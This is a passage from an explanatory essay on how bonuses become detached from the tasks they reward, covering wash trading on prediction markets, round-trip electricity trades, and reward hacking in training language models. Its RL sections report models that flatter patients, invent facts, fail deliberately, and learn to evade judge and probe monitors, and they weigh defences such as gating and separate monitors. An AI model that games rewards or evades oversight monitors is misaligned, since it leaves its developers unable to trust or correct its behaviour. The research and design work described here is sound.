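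A market maker that closes every position starts at 1, and its customers, who trade only with it and hold their shares to the end, start at 0. The market maker's score m and the customers' score c settle where m = ½ + ½c and c = ½m, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. Two wash traders who trade only with each other start at 1 and stay there. If they do 5% of their trading with outsiders who score 0, they settle at about 0.95. The second step therefore separates the market maker from the wash traders, although all three started at 1.

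In the third step, the program flags a trade as likely wash trading if both accounts reach a threshold. For each market, it chooses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that minimises trading between flagged and unflagged accounts. If this trading makes up more than 10% of the flagged accounts' volume at every threshold, the program flags nothing in that market.

In one market, traders bet on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1.0% and 1.5% in 2024. Two accounts, MAY175 and MAY176, passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then an outsider's order took the other side of one of their trades, which left both accounts exposed until they could sell. The program flagged five accounts that made up 57% of this market's volume. An older method, which looks for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged, can miss groups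 whose trades start or end with an outsider.

There is no list of confirmed wash trades to test the program against, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence of common ownership. They found 1,028 accounts linked by direct transfers of money, which they traced to a single account that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The linked accounts had traded $407 million, almost all of it in sports markets, and lost $511 in total. The program flagged 99.9% of their trades with one another without using the transfer data, which is good evidence that it can find such groups.

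The program also flagged 80.5% of the volume that the older method identified, while the older method identified only 26.5% of the volume that the program flagged. The speed at which accounts closed positions, which was not an input to the program, gives some further support. Among high-scoring accounts that closed positions, 44% typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones.

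In the tests, the program flagged only 8.7% of the trading within a group of 890 accounts that passed shares around in threes, because the group sometimes failed to close its positions. It flagged nothing in another group of about 1,800, whose central account always kept some shares in reserve. The tests also don't measure how often the program flags honest traders. Sirolly and colleagues found some of the test groups by looking for accounts that traded mostly with one another, which is also what the program looks for, so the high detection rates for those groups are weaker evidence that it works.

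Over the whole period, the program flagged 24.2% of all shares traded. With one fixed threshold for every market, it would have flagged 18.0% at 0.99 and 29.2% at 0.9, so the estimate depends moderately on the settings. Wash trading began to rise in July 2024, reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December, and remained common until late April 2025. It then stayed below 5% for most of the summer and rose again to about 20% in early October. The table shows how much wash trading varied by market type.

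| Type of market | Share of volume flagged, whole period | Highest week | Week starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% | 21 October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95% | 24 March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60% | 23 December 2024 |
| Cryptocurrency | 3% | 21% | 6 October 2025 |

These are percentages of shares, so they are a poor guide to how much of the money on Polymarket was involved. Many wash traders chose shares that cost a fraction of a cent, which produce a lot of volume for little money. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, customers traded 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the program flagged 98.5% of that volume. Fewer than 10% of markets had any wash trading.

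Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, concluded in 2024 that about a third of trading in Polymarket's market on the American presidential election was likely wash trading. But Sirolly and colleagues' program flagged nothing in the three largest markets, including those on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win. It found no threshold that separated a closed group cleanly enough. This does not establish that the trading was genuine, since wash traders who mix with a large enough crowd could escape this method.

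Sirolly and colleagues do not claim to know the traders' motive. The traders may have hoped for an airdrop, in which a company gives free cryptocurrency tokens to its past users, often according to how much they traded. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would hold one. Any traders hoping for it were paying for a bonus of unknown size that might never arrive. The largest group had 109,142 accounts, traded 933 million shares and lost $64,160, or about 7 cents per thousand shares, so even a small chance of a handout could have been worth the loss. Polymarket also ranks markets on its home page by volume, so some traders may have wanted to draw attention to a market.

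Sirolly and colleagues consider two explanations for the fall in detected wash trading in the spring of 2025. Polymarket may have acted against wash traders, or the traders may have learned to avoid closed groups. The share of trading by accounts that both buy and sell fell at the same time. This fits a real decline, since repeated buying and selling is the cheapest way to produce volume.

### Kalshi's ether contracts

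Researchers can see both accounts in every Polymarket trade, but most exchanges keep that information private. In September 2026, this led to a dispute over Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated prediction market that also offers perpetual futures. These are contracts that follow a price and never expire. Some of them follow the price of ether, a cryptocurrency.

The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades from Kalshi's public data. Nearly half of them, making up 63% of the total value, had the same dollar size. Pluang's *Kalshi's ether perpetual futures market faces w...* (2026) adds that this size stayed constant for hours while ether's price changed, and that similar patterns appeared in Kalshi's other perpetual futures. Critics suspected wash trading, but nobody outside Kalshi could confirm it because the public data do not identify the traders.

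Kalshi (2026) denied the accusation on 22 September. Its software stops traders from trading with themselves, and the company bans trading with a partner and monitors for it. Kalshi said the trades came from a programme that pays market makers a flat fee to keep offers to buy and sell open. In its example, a firm receives $100,000 a month for keeping offers of at least $5,000 on both sides, no more than 0.1% apart, for 95% of every hour. The fee does not rise with the volume traded. Kalshi also refunds trading fees to certain professional firms, but under its filing, they cannot get back more than they were charged.

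This is a plausible explanation of the repeated size. If a market maker always offers the same dollar amount and other traders keep taking all of it, the record will be full of identical trades. The flat fee also weakens the motive for wash trading, since a market maker would earn no more by trading with a partner than if nobody took its offers. Refunded fees make wash trading nearly free for the firms that receive them, but those firms still need a reason to do it. Critics can point to a motive for the exchange, because volume matters to it and Kalshi was in talks to raise about $1 billion, according to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026), but that isn't evidence that wash trading took place.

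Kalshi also argues that one side lost money. Hundreds of separate traders took the offers and were fairly consistently right about the price, while the market maker was consistently wrong. In wash trading, Kalshi argues, volume would rise without either side gaining or losing money.

A loss on one account proves little, because the same owner may hold the accounts that gained. Therzia, taken alone, did lose $14,947 on the baseball game. Suppose a market maker receives $100,000 a month from Kalshi and loses $60,000 to the traders who take its offers. If the traders are strangers, it keeps $40,000 and they earn $60,000 by reacting faster than it did. If it secretly owns their accounts, it keeps the whole $100,000. The public record of trades would look the same in both cases. The number of traders is stronger evidence than the loss, provided they really are independent, and Kalshi can judge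 this better than Polymarket because it checks its customers' identities.

The following records would help to distinguish a subsidised market maker from an agent that has decoupled.

| Record | Subsidised market-making | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the accounts and sources of their money | Unrelated | Shared, or money flows back to the market maker |
| The market maker's trading partners | Many, in changing proportions | A few accounts, or many that trade with nobody else |
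| Ether's price on other exchanges just before a trade | Has often moved in the other trader's favour | Has no regular connection with the trade |
| Outsiders' attempts to take the offers | Often succeed | Often fail, because a partner gets there first |

The third record is a direct test of Kalshi's explanation. If fast traders were exploiting a slow market maker, ether's price elsewhere should usually have moved before they traded. Ownership records are the most decisive evidence, because partners could arrange their trades to imitate the other patterns. A market maker's hedges on other exchanges would not settle the question, since honest market makers hedge too.

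BigGo Finance reported on 1 October that the CFTC was examining more than $5 billion of the recurring ether trades. In August, CFTC staff had warned in a letter about payments that cover market makers' losses, but that warning applies only partly to this case. Kalshi, in its defence, describes a market maker that regularly lost money and received a fee. A flat fee doesn't guarantee a profit, because a market maker that loses more than the fee still loses money overall.

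Kalshi also ran a separate programme that did reward volume. It filed to end this programme no earlier than 13 October, without giving a reason. When the programme began in September 2025, it covered trades at prices between 3 and 97 cents. Those are prices for contracts on events, so ending the programme is little evidence about ether, though critics could take it as an admission. Kalshi did not give up on rewards for trading either. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Files a Deposit and Trading Rewards Programme Worth Up to $5,000*, reports that it had just filed a two-year programme of bonus credits for customers who deposit money and trade.

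### Watching the rewards during training

Unlike Kalshi's critics, the designer of an RL system can see everything the agent does and every reward it receives. But many rewards are the sum of several parts, and if she watches only the total, she may miss a change in how much each part contributes. The table compares two models on the medical task, one that ignores the patients' suggestions and is right 60% of the time, and one that agrees with every patient. It assumes that the first model never makes the same mistake as the patient.

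| Average points per question | For matching the physician | For agreeing with the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Agrees with every patient | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If training turned the first model into the second, the total reward would rise by a quarter while the number of right answers fell by a sixth. A designer who logged the two parts of the reward separately would see this at once. She could also measure exposure by subtracting the average reward for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The first model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so its exposure is 1. The second also earns 1 point for a right answer, but it earns half a point for a wrong one, so its exposure is 0.5.

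Another warning sign is that the reward the agent receives stops correlating with the one the designer cares about. The computer scientist Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where the two rewards are correlated for the policy that training starts from, but lose that correlation as training raises the reward the agent receives.

A third task from Wong and colleagues shows how that could happen. A model writes short biographies of historical figures and earns points for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. Before training, a more detailed biography may well be better, but once the model learns to invent facts, more detail can mean more errors. Somebody has to check a sample of the biographies at intervals to notice this change. With 200 biographies in each sample, chance alone moves a correlation near zero by about 0.07, so a gradual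 decline may take several samples to show up.

Measuring exposure can also detect some changes that measuring correlation can't. In the medical example, when the model agrees with everybody, its reward is still perfectly correlated with being right, but the difference in reward between being right and being wrong has halved.

Checking samples by hand is slow, so designers also use monitors, programs that flag suspicious responses automatically. Many designers then penalise the model for flagged responses, which means the model is now training against the monitor. Wong and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, training it on the programming task ten times with each type of monitor. The loophole in that task is tampering rather than decoupling, but a monitor for either can fail in the same way.

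The researchers tried two kinds of monitor: a probe, which is a small program that reads the model's internal activity, and a much larger language model that judged the model's responses. They set both to flag about 5% of honest responses by mistake. That error rate matters a lot when cheating is rare. Each training step used 256 responses. If five of them cheated and the monitor caught four, it would also flag about 13 honest ones, so about three quarters of the responses it penalized would be honest.

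With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong one at random a fixed share of the time. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor repeats its mistakes, so the model can learn to produce the kinds of response the monitor misjudges. It can't learn to exploit random mistakes because they follow no pattern. With the 90% monitor, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8 points, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

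The model learned to evade both real monitors, a judge and a probe. With the judge, its cheating responses included more text explaining or justifying the code, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss such responses. With the probe, it first cheated in ways the probe had never recognised, and later its internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy by the end of training. Letting a judge reason before it answered improved one judge model and made another worse.

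A more specialised probe did better. Wong and colleagues trained it on cheating responses from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those runs with the probe, none ended in reward hacking, and the model's internal activity did not shift to avoid the probe. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems. But in those runs the model learned to lower the probe's scores, so a fall in flagged responses would have overstated the probe's success.

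Frequent or large penalties suppress cheating more, but they also teach the model more about how to avoid the monitor. One way around this is to keep a second monitor that measures cheating without affecting the reward, so that training does not directly optimize against it. The second monitor should make different errors from the first. If both fail to detect the same responses, training against the first will also produce cheating that the second misses.

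## Payment rules that resist it

Monitoring leaves the agent with the same reason to decouple, and may only lead it to hide what it does. A designer can instead change the payments so that decoupling earns nothing. A theorem about inequalities gives the exact condition for ruling out a risk-free bonus.

### When a scheme allows a risk-free bonus

The designer first lists everything an agent could do without doing the task, such as each trade it could place. For each item, she writes down the agent's net gain in every possible outcome, including bonuses and fees. The agent can combine the items in any amounts. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

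- Some combination makes a profit in every outcome.
- There are probabilities for the outcomes under which no item makes a profit on average.

A combination that profits in every outcome is a risk-free bonus. If the designer can find the probabilities instead, no such combination exists.

*Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) gives the general result, which goes back to the mathematician Jean Ville. Let A be the table of gains, with a row for each outcome and a column for each item. Either some list of nonnegative amounts x makes every entry of Ax positive, or some list of nonnegative weights p, not all zero, makes every entry of pA zero or less. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

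The two statements cannot both be true, because a mixture of items that each lose money or break even on average cannot make money on average. The case with only two outcomes illustrates why one of them must be true. The designer could plot every combination on a graph, with the gain in one outcome on the horizontal axis and the gain in the other on the vertical axis. The combinations fill a wedge that starts at zero. If the wedge does not enter the top right quarter, where both gains are positive, she can draw a straight line through zero that separates the two areas. The slope of that line gives the probabilities.

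Finance relies on a closely related theorem. Border (1984) explains in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory* that either investors can build a portfolio that costs nothing, never loses money and sometimes pays, or a dollar in each future outcome has a positive price today and those prices account for the price of every asset. Finance theory assumes that free portfolios do not last, because investors rush to buy them and push up their price. Demand cannot raise the price of a bonus paid at a fixed rate, so the bonus stays free until somebody changes the rule.

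The PJM round trips are a simple test case. Suppose the surplus payment is $2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the fees are $1, which are City Power's figures rounded to the nearest dollar. Suppose also that the real-time price difference ends up either $5 above or $5 below the day-ahead difference.

| Trade of 1 MWh | Difference ends $5 higher | Difference ends $5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +$6 | −$4 |
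| B to A | −$4 | +$6 |
| **Both** | **+$2** | **+$2** |

The trade from A to B makes money on average if the chance of a rise is above 40%, and the trade from B to A does if it is below 60%. At least one of them is therefore profitable whatever the chance is, so no probability would rule out a risk-free bonus. If the fees were $2, each trade would gain or lose exactly $5, and both would break even at a probability of one half. In general, the average gains on the two trades add up to 2(m − f), where m is the payment and f the fee, so both gains can be zero or less only if m is no more than f.

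The condition rules out only sure gains. City Power also made one-way trades on routes where prices hardly moved. With the same payment and fees, such a trade would normally gain $1 but lose $4 if the price moved $5 against it. It would break even if that happened 20% of the time, so the scheme passes the test on this trade. But if the true chance is 1%, the trader makes 95 cents on average and hardly ever loses. A designer who finds probabilities that satisfy the condition should also check whether anyone could believe them.

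The test also compares every item with a gain of zero, which an agent gets by walking away, but a language model in training can't walk away. With the logarithmic score, deliberate failure earned zero, so it was not a risk-free bonus, but it still scored higher than an honest attempt at a hard question. For such agents, the designer should first subtract the average reward for an honest attempt from every entry in the table.

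Stronger guarantees are hard to get. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any bonus makes a reward hackable, even if the designer considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible. Some simplified rewards are safe when the list of policies is finite, so a designer can check the strategies she has listed, but she can't expect a rule that is safe against every possible strategy.

### Paying on net positions

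PJM paid traders for every MWh they traded in either direction. If it had paid only for the difference between the two directions, City Power's 450 megawatts each way on 7 July would have cancelled out. The firm would have received nothing and lost $18,883 in fees.

The result depends on how the payer nets the trades. Chen's early trades ran from A to B and from B to C. A payer that compares routes would find no overlap and pay for both, while one that compares points would cancel the two positions at B and pay for a single trade from A to C, which halves the bonus. Chen would still have had little exposure, because prices at A and C usually moved together. Netting would not have affected City Power's trades between two points with identical prices. The payer could address those by giving less weight to routes where prices rarely change, which it could find with much the same ranking that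 City Power's owner used.

Netting is a poor rule when the payer wants the trading itself. A market maker who buys 1,000 shares from one customer and sells them to another ends the day with a net position of zero, but both customers got the trade they wanted. Paying market makers for keeping offers open, as Kalshi says it does, avoids this problem.

A more serious weakness is that one agent can pose as several. Let g(n) be the bonus for a net position of n, with a negative n for the opposite direction, and suppose that an account with no position gets nothing. Somebody with two accounts can hold n in one and −n in the other, and collect

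g(n) + g(−n)

with no overall exposure. To bring this to zero, the payer must charge one side exactly what it pays the other. Dividends already work this way, since a short seller owes the share's lender the same dividend that a shareholder receives. A bonus meant to encourage trading in both directions can't work this way, so it needs fees or reliable identity checks. Chen traded through three companies and could have put the two halves of each round trip in different ones.

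Agents can also hedge without the payer knowing. If Mylan had counted only votes backed by net economic ownership, Perry's 26.6 million hedged shares would have had no votes. But to apply that rule, Mylan would have needed to know about Perry's swaps, which were private contracts.

The arbitrage-free rule that Neyman and Roughgarden found for forecasters is a form of netting that doesn't require the payer to know who is colluding. With k forecasters, the payer gives each one her own quadratic score, minus (k − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus a small correction that also depends only on the others. A forecaster working alone can't affect the last two terms, so she still does best by reporting honestly.

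The rule makes a forecaster's pay very noisy. The multiplier is 4 with three forecasters and 81 with ten, so her pay depends mostly on her colleagues, and she earns more when they do badly. If everyone forecasts well, the amount subtracted exceeds her own score, and the payer has to add a fixed fee to persuade anyone to take part. The theorem takes the number of forecasters as given, so it doesn't cover a person who signs up under several names to collect several fees.

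This rule, too, prevents only guaranteed gains. Neyman and Roughgarden found a case where every colluder expects to gain, by her own beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) later presented rules that prevent such expected gains too.

### Keeping the bonus below the cost of getting it

On 18 August 2010, PJM instead proposed to stop making traders reserve transmission for up-to-congestion trades. Only trades with paid transmission had qualified for the surplus, so the change also ended the surplus payments, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM's Solution to Alleged Manipulation of Energy Markets* (2010) explains. Honest speculators lost the payments too, but they no longer had to pay for transmission they did not use.

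Monitoring Analytics, the firm that watches PJM's markets for abuse, objected that dropping the charge would in effect create a new kind of bet, which PJM's members had not endorsed. FERC replied that PJM already allowed these trades (quoted in PJM's *Prior FERC Acknowledgement of UTCs*, 2013). It accepted the change on 17 September as a temporary solution and asked PJM to report by the end of the year on whether there were alternatives.

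PJM also changed the payments to customers with non-firm transmission, a cheaper service that the operator can interrupt when lines are full. Under the old rules, these customers could receive more than they had paid for transmission, as Troutman Energy Report had pointed out. PJM reduced their share of the surplus to reflect the discounted rate they paid.

In general, this rule refunds a fraction k ≤ 1 of each participant's own fees, so a pair of opposite trades loses 2(1 − k)f whatever the outcome. Unlike netting, this works even if the agent has many accounts or a partner the payer doesn't know about, because every extra trade incurs its own fee.

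Capping each payment at the trading fee can fail when an agent collects from more than one payer. Suppose an exchange charges $1 a trade and refunds 60 cents, while a company promoting a new token pays traders another 60 cents. Each payment is below the fee, but the total is $1.20. If the exchange refunds the whole fee, wash trading is free, and any bonus from elsewhere makes it profitable.

The main drawback is that a bonus smaller than the fee is only a discount, so it can't pay people to do something useful that would otherwise lose them money. A payer can offer a larger bonus by raising the cost of hedging, as bookmakers do with wagering requirements, but honest customers bear that cost too. In reinforcement learning (RL), a loop may lose the agent only a fraction of a point, so any bonus would have to be even smaller. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by taking the bonus back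 when the agent reverses the step.

### Capping the bonus

In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents in a simulated grid of rooms to follow instructions such as putting a red ball next to a green key. The agent received a reward only for finishing, so the researchers added a bonus for simpler steps, such as going to the red ball. Because an earlier agent had learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles to collect bonuses, they gave the bonus for each kind of step at most once per run. If the agent finished the task, they subtracted all its bonuses from the final reward, so a successful run earned the same total as it would have without bonuses.

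An agent that failed kept its bonuses. This deliberately leaves a small risk-free bonus in the scheme, since the agent can go to the ball and then do nothing useful. The researchers could have taken the bonuses back from failed runs as well, but those runs would then have earned nothing in total, which might have slowed learning. Instead they kept each bonus small enough that a failed run could never earn more than a run by the best policy. A sufficient limit is

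λ < γᴴ r / N,

where λ is the bonus, H the most steps a run can last, r the reward for finishing on the last of them, N the number of different steps that earn a bonus, and γ the discount factor.

The reward for finishing at step t was 20 × (1 − 0.9t/H) points, so finishing on the last step, H, earned 2. One task had 36 kinds of rewarded step. Without discounting, each bonus would have to be below 2/36, or about 0.056 points, to keep failure from being the better choice. If the designer knows that a good agent needs at most half the available time, finishing is worth at least 11 points and the limit rises to about 0.31, so she can offer a more useful bonus.

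Mirchandani and colleagues tested the bonus on six groups of tasks, with three runs per method on each. It sped up learning on four, including one where the agent had to find the right key before it could open a door. It made no difference on a group where going to an object was nearly the whole task, and helped only slightly on one with over 1.5 million possible instructions. The bonus also required 15,000 labelled examples for each low-level task to train the program that detected when the agent had completed a step.

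A cap usually limits decoupling without ending it. In the carbon-credit scheme, several plants produced up to the crediting limit and then stopped. Capping the bonus per person also gives people a reason to open more accounts. If an exchange pays at most $100 per account, a trader with 1,000 accounts can collect $100,000. An honest participant who reaches the cap has no reason to do more, which is a loss if the payer wanted more.

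### Paying only for success

Gating means paying the bonus only if the task itself succeeded, so an agent that fails on purpose gets nothing. Gating also increases the agent's exposure to the outcome, because failure costs it the bonus as well as the outcome pay.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used a gated bonus to train language models on mathematics. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and earned 1 point for each right one. The researchers wanted it to explore different methods, so they added a bonus for solutions that differed from the other seven in their wording or formulas. The reward for each solution was

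r + λ · min(d, 0.65) · r,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d measures how different the solution is, from 0 to 1. The weight λ was 0.1 and fell during training, so the bonus never exceeded 0.065 points.

The researchers compared the gated bonus with bonuses paid on wrong solutions only, on all solutions, and on all solutions with a penalty for length. The first two alternatives severely reduced accuracy on test problems. The model wrote much longer solutions, which made it easier for them to be different. The length penalty stopped solutions from getting longer, but accuracy was still poor. With the gated bonus, a model that used both measures of difference averaged 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, against 40.7% for a similar method with no bonus. The researchers did not test the 0.65 limit on its own.

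Such a small bonus can do so much damage, even though a right answer earns a full point, probably because the training method compares solutions to the same problem, subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of eight solutions are right and there is no bonus, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are wrong, but four earn a bonus of 0.05 and four earn 0.03, they also score +1 and −1. On problems the model can't solve, it therefore learns as strongly from differences in the bonus as it would from a right answer, however small the bonus is. Gating prevents this because all eight wrong solutions earn zero.

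Other experiments point the same way, though some are small. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) paid 0.6 for a correct proof plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, as judged by another language model. Accuracy was 45.65% with full gating, 41.30% with partial gating and 39.13% with none. But only 46 of the 151 problems were left for testing after training, so those percentages are 21, 19 and 18 right answers, and the differences could easily be luck. A more telling result is that, without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers scored high enough on reasoning to earn at least three quarters of the quality bonus.

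*OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that looks up evidence before judging long answers. The model searched too much when the bonus for using search tools was ungated and too little when there was no bonus, which supports gating the bonus rather than removing it.

The gate has to cover the agent's whole result. Suppose PJM had paid the surplus only on trades that made money from price changes. One half of a round trip makes money whenever the price difference changes, so City Power would have collected $1.97 once and paid 87 cents twice, for a nearly certain profit of 23 cents a pair. Gating also doesn't stop an agent from repeating a rewarded step several times before succeeding, so a bonus for steps also needs a cap or a penalty for undoing them.

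Gating defeats the purpose of some bonuses. If a model earned its calibration bonus only on right answers, it would do best by always stating 100% confidence, and users would learn nothing from its stated confidence. For such bonuses, a small enough weight works better than gating.

### When success is rare

An agent learns nothing from a gated bonus until it succeeds. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail on about 43% of problems. With a 1% chance, that rises to about 92%. A bonus for partial progress would help most on the problems where every attempt fails.

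*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training language models with little computing power, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma suggests giving partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, and gating on correctness once the model starts to exploit a reward with several parts. This is sensible, but the designer has to notice when the exploitation starts.

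*VeriGate* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps only when the outcome gives no signal, for example because every attempt failed. Step scores and accuracy rose more closely together than when step scores replaced the outcome reward. But this method rewards steps on exactly the problems where a model can get no reward for being right, so it depends heavily on a scorer that is hard to exploit.

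Designers can also gate the reward on signs of cheating when they can't check success directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a detector to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. Among responses that had scored highly, genuine ones kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Making the gate stricter improved both honesty and usefulness up to a point, beyond which it also suppressed genuine work. The gate depends on its detector, which the agent may learn to evade.

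### What the extra risk costs

People generally want more pay for bearing risk. Suppose a worker has $50,000 and would receive a certain bonus of $10,000. The company decides instead to pay a bonus only if her project succeeds, which has a 50% chance. If she values money by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to her, the company has to offer $22,000 to leave her as well off as before. That costs it $11,000 on average, $1,000 more than the certain bonus. If the chance of success is 10%, it has to offer about $260,000, which costs $26,000 on average. The less likely success is, the more it costs the company to make the bonus depend on it.

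She may also become too cautious. Suppose she can choose between a project with a 90% chance of earning the company $1 million and one with a 30% chance of earning it $5 million. The riskier project earns more on average, $1.5 million against $0.9 million. But if the bonus for success is fixed, she is three times as likely to get it by picking the safer project. The company could make the bonus grow with the profit. That would help with this choice but expose her to still more risk.

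Extra exposure also gives her more reason to hedge. At a 50% chance of success, the $22,000 bonus is worth $11,000 on average, but she would trade it for any guaranteed amount above $10,000 to avoid the risk. A bank could offer her $10,500, and both would gain at the company's expense if she then stopped trying. Gating can therefore create demand for the private hedges it is meant to make pointless, so a company may also need to ban hedging.

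An RL agent that maximises its average reward does not need extra reward for taking risks. But it can still settle on a safe behaviour early in training, as the walking robot did when it learned to stand still.

### Paying for one task at random

Blanco and colleagues' remedy for hedging in experiments is to pay for only one task, chosen at random, at a higher rate. It works less well against people who are after a bonus.

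Suppose one task pays £10 if a share rises and another pays £10 if it falls. Each costs £5 to enter and carries a £1 bonus for taking part. Somebody who enters both gains £2 whatever the share does. If the payer instead tosses a coin to choose one task and pays only for that one, at double the rate, the entrant gains £12 when the coin picks the winning task and loses £8 when it picks the losing one. She no longer has a sure gain, but she still makes £2 on average whether the share rises or falls.

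A cautious person might refuse that gamble if she could take it only once. Over 10,000 rounds with a separate coin toss each time, she would make £20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £1,000. An agent that cares only about its average pay would enter both tasks even if there were only one round. Random payment therefore suits a short experiment with cautious people, but it is a poor defence against professional traders. In RL it would mostly add noise to training.

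The payer's average cost stays the same if participants behave the same way, but honest participants bear the risk of the coin toss too. That risk is acceptable in payment for an hour in a laboratory, but much less so in a salary.

### Paying for the final state

If the reward depends only on the difference between the final state and the starting state, the agent earns nothing by undoing a step and repeating it. Potential-based shaping spreads that reward across the steps, so the agent still gets some guidance along the way.

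The agent may still reach a final state that scores well without having done the task. Designers can easily miss this, as Hu and colleagues' diversity bonus shows. They proved that the bonus could not change the best policy because it took a potential-based form. But their calculation shows that the bonuses for each word add up to the score of the finished solution, apart from discounting, which is the leftover term Grześ warned about. Setting the final potential to zero would have restored the guarantee but also removed the bonus. The versions without the gate did badly in their experiments, so the gate gave protection that the proof had not.

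Agents can also make the starting state worse. If a government pays a factory for cutting its emissions below last year's, the factory can emit more this year to earn more next year. The payer needs a starting figure that the agent can't influence, such as the emissions of a well-run factory of the same kind.

Checking the state only once creates another loophole, which Compaq used by briefly owning shares to collect a dividend. A minimum holding period makes such brief ownership riskier.

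Paying for the final state can be unfair to honest agents when other people affect it. A cleaner who tidies a room earns nothing if somebody else makes a mess before the inspection. This rule also gives no reward for useful work that ends where it began, such as a lap of a racetrack, unless the payer records the work as part of the state.

### Which rules stop which methods

Most schemes need more than one of these rules, because a rule that stops one way of decoupling often does nothing about another.

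| Way of decoupling | Rules that stop it | Rules that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite positions in one account | Paying on the net position; keeping the bonus below the fees | Paying only on winning trades, if the bonus exceeds the fees for both; a cap, which only limits the amount |
| Opposite positions in several accounts | Keeping the total bonus below the fees; charging one side what the other receives | Netting or capping each account separately |
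| Nearly riskless one-way trades | Keeping the bonus below the fees; paying less where prices rarely move | Netting |
| A private hedge with a bank | A hedging ban the payer can enforce; a bonus smaller than the cost of the hedge | Netting only the positions the payer can see; gating, because the bank can take on that risk too |
| Buying shares briefly for a tax credit | A minimum holding period that excludes hedged days | Paying whoever owns the shares on one date |
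| Undoing a step and repeating it | Paying for the change from start to finish; potential-based shaping | Gating alone; a cap, which only limits the number of repeats |
| Making waste in order to destroy it | Limiting credits to the waste a well-run plant would make | A higher limit |
| Failing on purpose to secure a bonus | Gating; for a calibration bonus, a small enough weight | A strictly proper score alone; random payment, if the agent maximises its average reward |
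| Using one task to insure another | Paying for one task at random, if the agent is cautious and plays only a few times | Paying for every task |
| Forecasters who agree on their answers | Making a group's total pay depend only on its average forecast, which stops sure gains | Separate strictly proper scores; paying one forecaster at random |
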